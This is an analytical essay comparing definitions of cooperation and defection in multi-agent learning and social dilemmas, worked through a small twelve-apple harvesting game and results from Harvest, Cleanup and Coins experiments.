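Mutual cooperation pays player 2 twice as much as player 1. An account reprinted by Econlib (2013) describes one of the players, the economist Armen Alchian, as slow to return the other's cooperation. In the commenter's reading, the disadvantaged player thought it fair to defect now and then to even out the payouts, while the other player thought both should always cooperate and defected to get the partner to do so.

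If player 1 defected in one round out of five and player 2 always cooperated, each would average 0.6 points per round, and their combined average would fall from 1.5 to 1.2. With equal weights and mutual cooperation as the baseline, each of player 1's defections meets Turner's conditions, because player 1 gains 0.5 points and player 2 loses 2. The defections would not meet the conditions if player 1's points had four times the weight of player 2's, or if the baseline were the one-in-five arrangement.

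The commenter suggested asking instead whether a player deliberately chooses outcomes below the Pareto frontier, where one player could do better without the other doing worse. This test needs no weights. It treats the one-in-five arrangement as acceptable bargaining, because any schedule that gives one player more gives the other less. Mutual defection fails the test because both players would do better by cooperating.

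Turner replied that the test misses the standard case of defection. When one player defects against a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the outcome is usually on the Pareto frontier, because any change that helps the cooperator hurts the defector. Turner was not interested in a definition that didn't count this as defection. That seems right for labelling policies in social dilemmas, since exploiting a cooperator is the behaviour researchers most want to detect. But the commenter's test distinguishes fighting over shares from destroying value that both players could have had, which Turner's conditions do not.

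Another commenter wanted to define defection as benefiting from breaking an expected plan. Turner raised the case of players who all expect to receive none of a resource until one of them proposes dividing it equally. The commenter accepted that this could be a defection because it goes against what the players agreed. Under Turner's definition, it cannot be a defection because equal division is a Pareto improvement.

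### Niceness as an effect on another player

Eccles and colleagues developed their measure for a different purpose. They wanted to train an agent that would respond in kind to its partner's behaviour. Suppose player A is watching player B. The niceness of B's action is:

n(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is A's expected return when B is in state s, and Q(s, a) is A's expected return if B takes action a there. Niceness is positive if the action is better for A than what B usually does in that state, and negative if it is worse.

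To score a sequence T of t steps, they add up the niceness of the actions and give older ones less weight:

N(T) = Σᵢ₌₁ᵗ γᵗ⁻ⁱ n(sᵢ, aᵢ)

With γ set at 0.95, an action counts for about half as much after 14 steps and about 8 per cent as much after 50. A lower γ would make the agent forgive sooner.

The experiments paired two kinds of learner. An innovator learns only from its own reward in the game. An imitator also receives a penalty when its niceness differs from the innovator's:

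r = −[N(imitator) − N(innovator)]²

The imitator is penalized equally for being nicer or less nice than the innovator. If an innovator in Coins takes one of the imitator's coins, the innovator's niceness score falls, and the imitator can reduce its penalty by taking one of the innovator's coins. The innovator can therefore learn within a single episode that taking the imitator's coins brings retaliation.

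### Learned and hand-coded scores in three games

In 2019, Eccles and colleagues tested the method with one innovator and one imitator in Coins, and with one innovator and four imitators in Cleanup and Harvest. For comparison, they trained imitators that matched a score written by hand for each game.

| Game | Hand-coded score for an action | Learned niceness compared with the hand-coded score |
|---|---|---|
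| Coins | −1 for taking the partner's coin, otherwise 0 | Both gave a higher total than selfish learners |
| Cleanup | 1 for removing waste, otherwise 0 | Final return nearly as high |
| Harvest | For each apple eaten, the number of apples within two squares, up to 3 | Slower recovery and lower return |

In Coins, where the best possible total was about 50 points per episode, both kinds of imitator also led players to collect a larger share of their own coins. Neither matched the near-perfect cooperation of approximate Markov tit-for-tat. Eccles and colleagues think that method's abrupt switches between policies give a learning partner clearer feedback than gradual changes in niceness.

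The average niceness of −0.35 for picking up the wrong coin has the correct sign, but it is small for an act that reduces the partner's score by two points. This is probably in part because V already reflects the loss, since a player's steps toward its partner's coin lower the partner's expected return before the pickup.

In Cleanup, the imitators and innovator cleaned much more and earned much higher returns than selfish groups. Typically, the innovator went to the river from time to time and several imitators then joined it. Two further tests support the view that matching niceness caused the improvement. Imitators that only copied the innovator's action probabilities did no better than selfish players. Several copies of a trained innovator, placed together without imitators and left to continue learning, soon cleaned less and earned less.

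The evidence that the imitators followed the innovator is weaker for learned niceness than for the hand-coded score. Eccles and colleagues trained another neural network to predict the players' actions and used it to estimate how strongly each player influenced the others. The innovator's influence on imitators was 0.97 with the hand-coded score but only 0.35 with learned niceness, compared with 0.27 between selfish players.

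Groups took longer to improve in Harvest. Sustainability, expressed as a fraction of the episode, was about 0.1 for selfish groups and 0.5 for steady harvesting. Groups with imitators first learned to strip the map of apples, then recovered. As expected, they recovered sooner with the hand-coded score, since it counted eating isolated apples as harmful from the start.

High welfare in a game like Harvest is not enough to show that players have learned to take others into account, so the Harvest returns call for some caution. The more recent *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* tested a control agent in Commons Harvest that had its own reward rescaled and received no information about the other players. The lowest-earning player in groups of these agents had a higher return than the lowest-earning player in groups trained with any other method. These groups also had the highest Nash welfare,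 a measure based on the product of all returns. The 2019 tests that removed parts of the imitator could help rule out other explanations, but they were run in Cleanup, not Harvest.

### Equal roles and rare actions

An imitator learns the niceness of actions by watching the innovator, then uses the same estimates to judge its own actions. This works only if both players have the same actions, observations and payoffs. Even in Coins, Eccles and colleagues had to swap the coin colours in the innovator's view so that "the other player's coin" would look the same to both players. They conclude that their approach does not apply to asymmetric games. They suggest that indirect reciprocity, in which players respond to how someone has treated others, may work better there.

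The estimates are also poor for actions that the innovator rarely takes. If an innovator never fires its beam, the imitator has no examples of what firing does to others. The researchers therefore added a penalty for actions that were unlikely under the innovator's policy. With the penalty, results in Cleanup varied less between training runs, but the penalty also makes the imitator copy some of the innovator's ordinary behaviour, whether or not that behaviour affects anyone.

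A more basic problem for labelling policies is that niceness compares an action with what the same player usually does. Suppose a player can take its partner's coin, and the only effect is that the partner loses two points. If the player takes such coins 10 per cent of the time, the partner loses 0.2 points on average, so taking the coin has a niceness of −1.8. If the player takes them 90 per cent of the time, the average loss is 1.8 points and the niceness is only −0.2. If the player always takes them, the niceness is zero. With exact estimates, every policy's average niceness is zero in every state, however much the policy harms others.

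This problem has appeared in experiments with a similar measure. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) trains agents called Reciprocators, which keep a running balance of how much a partner has helped or harmed them. What a Reciprocator does to its partner in return offsets this balance and can bring it back to zero. At each step, the agent's extra reward is the existing balance multiplied by the effect of its own action on the partner, so it is rewarded for harming the partner when the balance is negative and for helping when the balance is positive.

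In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a Reciprocator and a selfish learner averaged rewards of −1.03 and −1.06, while two selfish learners averaged −1.98 each. But in a version where the agents learned from sampled play, the Reciprocator's rate of cooperation rose and fell in cycles. Zhou and colleagues explain that as the selfish learner's actions became predictable, the measured influence of those actions shrank towards zero, and the Reciprocator began to exploit the selfish learner. That exploitation and the selfish learner's renewed defection eventually brought the Reciprocator back to cooperation.

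Updating the estimates of normal behaviour slowly, from a store of past episodes, reduces the problem because a partner can't immediately make a harmful habit look normal. For labelling finished policies, it would be better to use a fixed baseline policy, as Turner does, and measure how each tested policy changes the other player's return.

### Harm without gain, and gain without social loss

Even with a shared baseline, the two approaches would label some actions differently. The table compares five possible actions in a two-player game with equal weights.

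| Change for the actor | Change for the other player | Turner's definition | Effect on the other player |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −2 | Defection | Harmful |
| +3 | −2 | Not a defection | Harmful |
| −1 | −2 | Not a defection | Harmful |
| +1 | +1 | Not a defection | Helpful |
| −1 | +3 | Not a defection | Helpful |

Turner's definition is yes-or-no, so a loss of 2 points to others counts the same as a loss of 200, provided that the actor gains and the total falls. Measuring the effect on others captures the size of the harm. It also detects spite, where a player gives up some of its own reward to hurt someone else. Turner's definition excludes spite because the actor doesn't gain.

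A measure that ignores the actor's payoff cannot distinguish a player who gains a lot by slightly harming someone else from one who does the same harm for no gain. It also doesn't explain why selfish learners would take the harmful action. Personal gain does explain this, so a definition of defection in a social dilemma should require it.

*Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (2025) offers a compromise in its definition of a "cooperate-defect pair". Players must prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and a player must never do worse when its partner switches from defecting to cooperating. The definition doesn't require defection to benefit the defector, so it separates which strategy is better for others from whether a selfish player has a reason to defect.

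## Whether the four views classify the same policies alike

Trained policies are awkward for comparing the four definitions, because a disagreement could come from uneven skill or noisy estimates of returns. The twelve-apple game, made up for this comparison, avoids both problems because it is small enough to solve by hand. Its rules resemble those of the fishery in *Cooperate or Collapse*, where a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish and the fish that the agents leave each month double, up to that limit.

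### The twelve-apple game

Two players share 12 apples for three steps. Each player tries to take a fixed number of apples at every step: 2, 3, 4 or 6. They pick at the same time, and if there aren't enough apples, they split them in proportion to what each tried to take. The apples they leave then double, up to a maximum of 12. A player's return is the total number of apples it collects, with no discounting.

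Suppose one player takes 3 and the other takes 4:

1. They take 7 of the 12 apples. The remaining 5 double to 10.
2. They take 7 of the 10. The remaining 3 double to 6.
3. They want 7 but find only 6. The first player gets three sevenths of them (2.57) and the other gets four sevenths (3.43).

Their returns are 8.57 and 11.43. If the second player takes 6 instead of 4, the apples run out sooner:

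1. They take 9 of the 12 apples. The remaining 3 double to 6.
2. They want 9 but find only 6, so one player gets 2 and the other gets 4. Nothing is left to grow back.
3. Neither player gets anything.

The returns are then 5 and 10. The table gives a player's return for every combination.

| | Partner takes 2 | Partner takes 3 | Partner takes 4 | Partner takes 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player takes 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
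| Player takes 3 | 9 | 9 | 8.57 | 5 |
| Player takes 4 | 12 | 11.43 | 8 | 5.6 |
| Player takes 6 | 12 | 10 | 8.4 | 6 |

Here, (3, 4) means that one player takes 3 per step and the other takes 4. The highest total is 20, at (3, 4), and the lowest is 12, at both (2, 2) and (6, 6). At (2, 2) the players waste regrowth because the stock can't rise above 12, and at (6, 6) they strip the map at the first step.

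### "Take 4" against a partner who takes 3

Suppose both players take 3, and one of them switches to 4. By harvesting rate, the switch is plainly a move towards greed. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, give a formula for the amount that each player can take while keeping the resource as close as possible to full:

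ψ = (Sρ − M) / (kρ)

Here S is the current stock, M the maximum stock, ρ the growth factor and k the number of players. With 12 apples, a growth factor of 2 and two players, ψ is (24 − 12)/4, or 3. Faulkner and colleagues call a policy cooperative if it aims to harvest at this threshold and defecting if it harvests more on average. "Take 3" is therefore cooperative, and "take 4" and "take 6" are defecting. Read literally, the rule does not label "take 2", because it harvests less than the threshold.

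The switch raises the total payoff from 18 to 20, so it is an improvement by that measure. Two players who each take 3 finish the game with 6 apples still on the map. At (3, 4) the stock falls from 12 to 10 to 6, but the pair loses only one apple to this decline before the game ends.

Under the baseline test, a switch is a defection if the player who switches gains and the total falls. With (3, 3) as the baseline and equal weights, switching to "take 4" isn't a defection, because the total rises. But the partner's return drops by 0.43, so the switch would be slightly harmful by a measure of its effect on the partner. The table compares all four policies against a partner who takes 3.

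| Policy | Change in own return from (3, 3) | Change in partner's return | Total | Baseline test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take 2 | −3 | 0 | 15 | Not a defection |
| Take 3 | 0 | 0 | 18 | Not a defection |
| Take 4 | +2.43 | −0.43 | 20 | Not a defection |
| Take 6 | +1 | −4 | 15 | Defection |

The classification of "take 4" is not very sensitive to the weights. The player gains 5.67 times as much as the partner loses, so the switch is a defection only if the partner's apples are weighted more than 5.67 times as heavily as the player's own.

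Agents built from language models have produced a similar mismatch between restraint and total payoff. Faulkner and colleagues had groups of agents harvest a shared resource for six cycles while electing leaders from four candidates with different social values. In groups of 20 GPT-4.1 agents prompted to be truthful, those whose candidates leaned competitive had the highest average total, 207, and kept the resource alive in every run. The competitive candidates took about 6.5 units per cycle, although the threshold was 2.5 with a full stock and average regrowth. Groups whose candidates leaned altruistic averaged 117 and probably left much of the resource unused. The result was reversed in groups of eight GPT-4o agents prompted to be deceptive, where those that leaned altruistic averaged 199 and those that leaned competitive averaged 122.

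### "Take 6" from different baselines

Whatever the partner does, "Take 6" has the highest harvesting rate and is the worst policy for the partner. Across each row of the payoff table, a player's return never rises as its partner takes more. In this game, therefore, ranking the four policies by harvesting rate gives the same order as ranking them by harm to the partner, apart from some ties.

The baseline test gives different answers for the same policy:

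- **From (3, 3):** the player gains 1 and the partner loses 4, so "take 6" is a defection.
- **From (4, 4):** the player gains 0.4 and the total falls from 16 to 14, so it is again a defection.
- **From (2, 2):** the player gains 6 and the partner loses 2. The total rises from 12 to 16, so it isn't a defection.
- **From (3, 4):** neither player gains by switching to 6, so it isn't a defection.

If the baseline is the pair's own behaviour, (6, 6), no switch counts as a defection, because neither player can gain by switching. A player who cut its harvest to 2 would raise the total return from 12 to 16 but lower its own from 6 to 4. The test therefore classifies neither player as defecting, even though they strip the map immediately and are, by harvesting rate, as greedy as possible.

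### The same policy as cooperator and defector

Leibo and colleagues start with a set of cooperative policies and a set of defecting policies, then check four inequalities. In the twelve-apple game, a researcher could choose any of the six pairs of policies and label the one that takes less as the cooperator.

| Cooperator / defector | R | S | T | P | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 / 3 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 9 | Fails R > P |
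| 2 / 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 8 | Fails R > P |
| 2 / 6 | 6 | 4 | 12 | 6 | Fails R > P |
| 3 / 4 | 9 | 8.57 | 11.43 | 8 | Fails 2R > T + S |
| 3 / 6 | 9 | 5 | 10 | 6 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 4 / 6 | 8 | 5.6 | 8.4 | 6 | Prisoner's Dilemma |

"Take 2" is the most restrained policy, but it can't be the cooperative policy in any of these comparisons, because two players who take 2 earn no more than two who take 6, and less than two who take 3 or 4.

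"Take 4" counts as cooperation when compared with "take 6". Compared with "take 3", it would count as defection, but that pair fails the third inequality because 2R is 18 and T + S is 20. *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (2026) uses this inequality to ensure that mutual cooperation is the best outcome for the group. "Take 3" and "take 4" still form a cooperate-defect pair, since each player wants the other to take less and each prefers the 9 they get when both take 3 to the 8 they get when both take 4. However, the group does best when one player takes 3 and the other takes 4.

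This comparison meets Hughes and colleagues' conditions for a social dilemma because 9 is more than both 8 and 8.57, a defector gains against a cooperator, and they have no counterpart to the third inequality. Willis and colleagues would reject it because the total falls when the second player switches to cooperation, as it did with their trained policies in Externality Mushrooms.

*Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (2025) provides a precedent for a policy that can be either a cooperator or a defector. It models debaters who want true beliefs but dislike changing their minds. Its "compromise" strategies build arguments from both debaters' beliefs. When debaters care little about truth, a compromise strategy is the cooperator, and the defector is a "conservative" strategy, under which at least one debater never has to change their mind. When they care more about truth, compromise becomes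 the defector, and the cooperators are "bold" strategies, which force more changes of mind. The labels in this model change along with the payoffs, whereas in the twelve-apple game the payoffs stay the same and only the alternative policy changes.

### Lopsided outcomes

The (3, 4) outcome is lopsided, but two players who met repeatedly could alternate who takes 4. Each would then average 10 apples per game, more than the 9 each gets when both take 3. A researcher who counts only (3, 3) as cooperation would record these players as never cooperating.

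*Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* shows how much this choice can matter with learning programs. The paper derives a rule for predicting, from the payoffs and learning settings, whether cooperation will dominate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. It then tests the rule on simulated runs, using a score where 1 is perfect and always guessing the same outcome earns at most 0.5.

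The rule scores about 0.95 if a run counts as cooperative whenever mutual defection occurs less than half the time, but only 0.6 to 0.7 if mutual cooperation must occur at least half the time. Much of the difference comes from runs near the predicted boundary, where one player often exploits the other. The players share the roles of exploiter and victim about equally, and alternating between them gives a higher average payoff than constant mutual defection. The paper cites this as a reason to count such runs as cooperative.

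A third criterion allows for the time that win-stay, lose-shift, the forgiving strategy behind the prediction, itself spends in mutual defection. It requires mutual cooperation for at least half as long as two players using that strategy would achieve. The score then rises to between 0.7 and 0.9. The choice of criterion can therefore greatly change how well the rule appears to predict cooperation.

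### All four policies at once

With all four policies available, the twelve-apple game has two kinds of equilibrium in which neither player randomises. In the first, (3, 4) or (4, 3), one player takes 3 and the other takes 4, and each choice is the best reply to the other. In the second, (6, 6), both players take 6.

Since (3, 4) also has the highest total, the game isn't a social dilemma under Lerer and Peysakhovich's definition, which requires that no cooperative pair be an equilibrium. Yet two of the comparisons above are Prisoner's Dilemmas. A researcher who tested only "take 3" and "take 6" would wrongly conclude that selfish players must ruin the resource, because adding "take 4" reveals an equilibrium in which they don't.

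*Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* defines a dilemma differently, and the twelve-apple game meets its three conditions. First, the cooperative action must be part of a profile with the highest average payoff, as "take 3" is in (3, 4). Second, the defecting action must be part of an equilibrium with a lower average payoff, as "take 6" is in (6, 6). Third, the two actions must form a cooperate-defect pair, which they do. Under this definition, a bad equilibrium is enough for a dilemma, even if there is also a good one.

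The two definitions imply different risks. If the players are at (3, 4), neither has a reason to leave. The same is true at (6, 6), even though both would earn more at (3, 4).

The total-payoff definition is also hard to apply to individual policies here. Both (3, 4) and (4, 3) are cooperative pairs, but combining the first player's policy from one with the second player's policy from the other gives (3, 3) or (4, 4), with totals of only 18 and 16. This violates the assumption that cooperative policies are exchangeable. The policy that maximizes the total depends on what the partner does. It is "take 4" if the partner takes 2 or 3, "take 3" if the partner takes 4, and "take 2" if the partner takes 6.

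### Different training, same policies

Suppose that two selfish learners start at (2, 2) and take turns switching to whatever earns them the most. The first to switch can earn at most 12 apples, by taking either 4 or 6. If it takes 4, its partner's best reply is to take 3, and they stay at (3, 4). If it takes 6, its partner's best reply is also 6, and they stay at (6, 6). The same training can therefore lead to a total of 20 or 12, depending on how the first player breaks the tie.

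Learners that also experiment may not stay at (3, 4). A player that takes 3 while its partner takes 4 earns only 0.17 more than it would by taking 6. If the partner alternates randomly between 4 and 6, and takes 6 more than about 15 per cent of the time, the player earns more on average by taking 6 too.

Learners trained on the sum of both returns always end at (3, 4) if they change one policy at a time and accept any change that raises the sum, because at least one player can raise it from every other combination of policies.

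Selfish training and common-reward training can therefore produce the same two policies. If policies are labelled by how they were trained, these two are defecting in the first case and cooperative in the second, even though their behaviour and payoffs are identical. Leibo and colleagues require the sets of cooperative and defecting policies not to overlap, so a researcher could not build a valid payoff matrix from this result.

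If the selfish learners settle at (6, 6) instead, the sets are distinct, but there is another complication. Common-reward training produces cooperators of two kinds, half taking 3 and half taking 4. Drawing both players' policies at random from these sets gives the following averages:

- R = (9 + 8.57 + 11.43 + 8) / 4 = 9.25
- S = (5 + 5.6) / 2 = 5.3
- T = (10 + 8.4) / 2 = 9.2
- P = 6

T is now slightly less than R, so there is fear but no greed, and the matrix is a Stag Hunt. Each kind of cooperator gave a Prisoner's Dilemma when compared separately with "take 6". Averaging over them changes the game because R then includes the productive (3, 4) combination, which neither separate comparison contained.

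### More steps and changing amounts

These results depend on the length of the game. With a fourth step, two players who take 3 earn 12 each, while the returns at (3, 4) stay at 8.57 and 11.43 because the apples have run out. If one of them switches to 4, both now earn less. The pair "take 3" and "take 4" has neither greed nor fear, so it isn't a dilemma, and the pair "take 3" and "take 6" becomes a Stag Hunt.

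This affects Faulkner and colleagues' argument that games of this general kind are sequential social dilemmas. They reason that cooperators can harvest forever, while any defection eventually destroys the resource, so mutual cooperation yields the most in the long run. They derive fear from the claim that mutual defection is better than being exploited. But in the longer twelve-apple game, a player who takes 3 while a partner takes 4 gets 8.57, more than the 8 each gets when both take 4. Faulkner and colleagues' game has random regrowth and more players, so the claim may still hold there, but it has to be checked for the policies being compared.

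Allowing only constant policies is a more serious restriction. Suppose players can make a new choice of 2, 3, 4 or 6 at each step. If both take 3 twice and then 6, they collect 12 apples each. Their total of 24 is the highest possible, and neither can gain by changing its policy alone. The pair (3, 4) is no longer an equilibrium, because the player who takes 3 can raise its return from 8.57 to 9.6 by taking 6 at the last step.

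*Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents* (2011) makes the general point that an equilibrium among a restricted set of policies need not be an equilibrium of the full game. However, an equilibrium of the full game remains one under any restriction that still allows its policies. For example, (6, 6) is an equilibrium with or without the restriction. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* recommends extending the set of strategies step by step so that the analysis approaches the original game.

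The harvesting rate is also the same for the policy of taking 3, 3 and then 6 as for "take 4", since a player following either one tries to take 4 apples per step on average. Yet two players who follow the first policy earn 12 each, while two who follow "take 4" earn 8 each. Their earnings differ because the players take the extra apples at different times.

The twelve-apple game provides several counterexamples, any one of which proves that the four definitions are not equivalent. None of them depends on differences in skill or errors in measurement. But the game can't show how often the definitions disagree about policies that learn to respond to their surroundings. To find that out for Harvest or Cleanup, researchers would have to apply all four definitions to the same trained policies.

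## Whether one scale can cover free-riders, over-harvesters, punishers and reciprocators

Researchers often write as though every policy falls somewhere on a scale from pure defection to pure cooperation. Leibo and colleagues suggest that cooperativeness may be "a graded quantity", and a behaviour metric with two cut-offs relies on that idea. Alternatively, "cooperative" may be a loose name for several traits, such as restraint, peacefulness and willingness to work for others, and a policy may have some of them without the rest.

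If cooperativeness is one quantity, measures of restraint, peace and work should mostly rank policies in the same order, and changing partners should not reverse that order. If it is several quantities, some policies will rank high on one measure and low on another.

### Five ways to defect

Players in Harvest and Cleanup can gain at others' expense in at least five ways. Each of them escapes some measure that researchers use.

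| Way of defecting | How it costs the other players | A measure that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Stripping a patch | No apples grow back there | Beam shots |
| Driving rivals off | Players who are hit lose time in which they could have harvested | Apples left on the map |
| Holding a territory | Others cannot reach part of the stock | Sustainability |
| Never cleaning | Others have to do the work that makes apples grow | Beam shots |
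| Cleaning only when apples run out | Apples grow slowly, then stop, before anyone acts | Tiles cleaned |

Players who strip a patch and players who hold a territory treat the apples in almost opposite ways. Perolat and colleagues ran an experiment in which only one of twelve players could use the beam. That player learned to patrol a small part of the map and keep the others out. It collected more apples than they did and generally kept a healthy stock inside its territory, while the eleven unarmed players stripped the area left to them.

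The armed player had a selfish reason to harvest carefully, since nobody else could take the apples it left to grow. It treated the apples better than any of the other eleven players did, but it also treated other players the worst, because the unarmed players could not attack anyone.

Perolat and colleagues then gave all the players the beam and varied the walls. Rewards were more unequal on maps where players could easily shut one another out. The first player to learn this could take most of the rewards for a long time, and on a map with one especially productive region, the others never caught up.

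In Partnership, a Harvest map from Guo and colleagues, each room has two entrances, so two players have to work together to defend it as their territory. They cooperate with each other to exclude everyone else. Whether they count as cooperators depends on whose interests the researcher includes.

The harm from over-harvesting also varies with the map. On Guo and colleagues' open map, a single defector was enough to cut the others' returns severely. Doing so on a map with two closed rooms took more than one defector, because a lone defector that had emptied the first room still had to find its way into the second.

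The two kinds of free-riding in Cleanup are easier to compare. A player that cleans only once the apples have run out does some of the work, so it is more cooperative than one that never cleans. A single scale works well here because the two policies differ only in how much they clean.

### Several ways to cooperate

In Wolfpack, the wolves cooperated either by meeting before hunting or by waiting beside the prey for a partner. If every capture involves both wolves, the lone-capture metric is zero for both policies, so they score as equally cooperative.

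The two policies might not score equally with a different partner. Suppose the partner always hunts alone. A wolf that waits beside the prey will probably be within the capture radius when the partner strikes, so the metric records a joint capture. A wolf that is still searching for its partner may be too far away. The waiting policy would then look more cooperative, although neither policy has changed.

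In Cleanup, players can divide the work by role or by time. The full-time cleaner that Willis and colleagues recorded is an example of dividing it by role. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), which introduced a widely used set of test games, includes partners that take turns. In one test, the partners clean for the first 250 steps, and the best response is to eat while they clean and clean while they eat.

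A count of tiles cleaned would probably rank a full-time cleaner above a turn-taker, but a measure of how evenly players share the work would rank the turn-taker higher. The turn-taker's policy also works better when the whole group adopts it, since seven turn-takers can feed themselves if they stagger their shifts, while seven full-time cleaners would never eat an apple.

The full-time cleaner may not have sacrificed anything either. By the end of training with reward exchange, each of the seven players kept a seventh of its reward and gave a seventh to each of the others, so the cleaner received as much as the players who picked the apples.

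### When two policies have no order

A cautious way to rank policies on several measures at once is to count policy A as at least as cooperative as policy B only if A scores at least as well on every measure. If A scores better on one measure and B on another, neither ranks above the other.

Suppose a territory-holder scores 0.9 for restraint and 0.3 for peace, while a peaceful over-harvester scores 0.4 and 0.8. Both totals are 1.2. The territory-holder leads by 2.1 to 1.6 if restraint counts twice, but the over-harvester leads by 2.0 to 1.5 if peace counts twice instead. A researcher can always produce a single ranking by choosing weights, but that choice then determines which policy ranks as more cooperative.

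One argument for a single scale is that such conflicts are rare, and that players who behave well in one respect usually behave well in others. The wide gap between selfish and altruistic players in most of Guo and colleagues' games partly supports this. The argument is weaker for players that punish, because what looks like aggression may protect the group.

### What beam use measures

Firing the beam is reasonable evidence of defection in Gathering, but in Harvest, Hughes and colleagues found players that used it to discourage over-harvesting.

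They had changed what these players learned from. Besides its own reward, each player received penalties for earning less or more than the others:

uᵢ = rᵢ − [α/(N − 1)] · Σⱼ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − [β/(N − 1)] · Σⱼ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

Here rᵢ is the player's reward, N is the number of players, and e is a running total of a player's rewards in which older rewards count for less. The α term penalises falling behind, which Hughes and colleagues compare to envy, and the β term penalises getting ahead, which they compare to guilt. They got their strongest results with α at 5. With five players, a player then loses 1.25 points at every step for each point by which a rival is ahead.

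An envious player can reduce this penalty by fining whoever is ahead. In Harvest, the players ahead are often those taking apples too fast, so the fines tend to fall on over-harvesters. One envious player among five was enough to raise the group's return, apple consumption and sustainability above the levels selfish learners reached.

This effect depended on timing. The damage from over-harvesting appears long after the act, but an envious player reacts as soon as a rival pulls ahead. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the envy signal, players did not learn to police effectively.

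Each fine reduced the players' combined score by 51 points, so it left the group better off only if it preserved more than 51 apples. In Cleanup, envious players brought no improvement. Hughes and colleagues explain that punishing a free-rider does not directly make cleaning more attractive, whereas in Harvest a player can avoid fines by harvesting less.

In another of their experiments, the same envy brought no benefit to the group. Two players collect apples in separate rooms, and one room starts with twice as many apples as the other. The player in the poorer room can press a button that removes all of its neighbour's uncollected apples. Envious players pressed the button, while selfish learners did not because they gained nothing from it.

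So the same preference protected the apples in Harvest but destroyed them in this game. Heavy use of a beam or a button shows that a player is willing to impose losses on others. To tell whether that helps or harms the group, researchers also need to know whom the player targets and how the targets respond.

Even closely related agents can differ in whom they punish. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested language models of several sizes in a game where players could contribute to the group and punish one another. It measured the slope of the punishment players received against their own contributions. A positive slope means that players who contributed more were punished more.

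The slope was 0.62 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 0.54 for one with 7 billion and 0.41 for one with 14 billion. A 32-billion-parameter model instead punished those who gave little. Where the tendency to punish high contributors was strongest, it appeared in the first round, before anyone had been punished, so it was not retaliation. The slope also changed substantially with the wording of the prompt, so it is hard to treat as a stable trait of the model.

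These results suggest that researchers should measure punishing and cooperating separately. *Emergence of cooperation under punishment* (2024) cites earlier models in which cooperators, defectors or both punish. In its own model of learners in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a count of punishments would indicate cooperation only because the rules let no one but cooperators punish, whereas in Gathering the same count would indicate defection.

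One possible fix is to count only hits on players who have done nothing wrong. Players would then no longer count as defectors for fining over-harvesters. But deciding who has done wrong requires a definition of defection, which the beam count was meant to provide.

Even giving up the tagging beam can help some players and hurt others. Perolat and colleagues looked at groups late in training in which more than five players did not tag. When one more player stopped tagging, the remaining taggers earned more and the other non-taggers earned less. They do not say why, but the extra non-tagger probably competes with the other non-taggers for the same apples. A scale that treats tagging as defection would count this switch as a move towards cooperation, although it hurts the players who were already cooperating.

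### Policies that depend on the partner

A reciprocator cooperates or defects depending on what its partner has done. For example, in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a grim trigger player cooperates until its partner defects, then defects in every later round. Two grim trigger players always cooperate with each other, so they earn the same as two unconditional cooperators. With a partner that always defects, a grim trigger player cooperates only in the first round.

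Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that two grim players get cooperative payoffs even though their policies don't cooperate in every state. After a defection, both would play in a way that keeps their total payoff low. Two grim players never reach such a state together, but the threat of this makes exploitation unprofitable. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore distinguish between policies that are cooperative from a given starting state and "perfectly cooperative" policies, which are cooperative from any state. Grim policies are cooperative from the start of the game but not perfectly cooperative.

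A few matches with a single partner are not enough to identify a reciprocator. An unconditional cooperator, a grim-trigger player and a tit-for-tat player behave the same way with a partner that always cooperates. A partner that always defects separates the unconditional cooperator from the other two. Telling grim trigger from tit-for-tat requires a partner that defects once and then cooperates, because tit-for-tat forgives the defection and returns to cooperating, while grim trigger keeps defecting. Eccles and colleagues therefore treat readiness to retaliate and readiness to forgive as separate properties.

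### Memory and patience

Reciprocators need some memory. In Coins, the screen shows where the players and coins are but not who took which coin earlier. A policy that sees only the current screen therefore treats a partner that has just taken its coin the same as one that has behaved well. Lerer and Peysakhovich conclude that such policies cannot maintain cooperation there. To add memory, a neural network can learn to carry information from step to step, or designers can supply a summary of the past, such as the running debit in approximate Markov tit-for-tat.

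Memory makes reciprocity possible but does not guarantee it. Two players with perfect memories can still defect forever, since neither gains by cooperating alone. Lerer and Peysakhovich found that players can learn mutual defection more readily than cooperation, even in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where they remember one round.

A player also has to care enough about later rewards for a threat to work. Garrido-Merchán calculates how much for a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Against a grim partner, cooperating forever earns 3/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Defecting earns 5 at once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + γ/(1 − γ) in total. Cooperation is at least as good when:

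γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 1/2

Tit-for-tat requires more patience because its punishment is shorter. A partner can alternate between defecting and cooperating, earning 5 and 0 in turn, for a total of 5/(1 − γ²). Cooperating throughout is at least as good only when:

γ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3

At a discount factor of γ = 0.6, a player facing tit-for-tat earns 7.5 by always cooperating and about 7.8 by alternating between defection and cooperation. Always cooperating is therefore not a best response to tit-for-tat, although it is one to grim trigger.

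Garrido-Merchán concludes that a reported cooperation rate is a property of the algorithm, memory and discount factor in combination. If one laboratory finds defection at γ = 0.4 and another finds cooperation at γ = 0.6, the difference may come entirely from the threshold at γ = 0.5 and reveal nothing about their algorithms. Similarly, comparing an algorithm with memory to one without it partly measures what the two kinds of policy can do.

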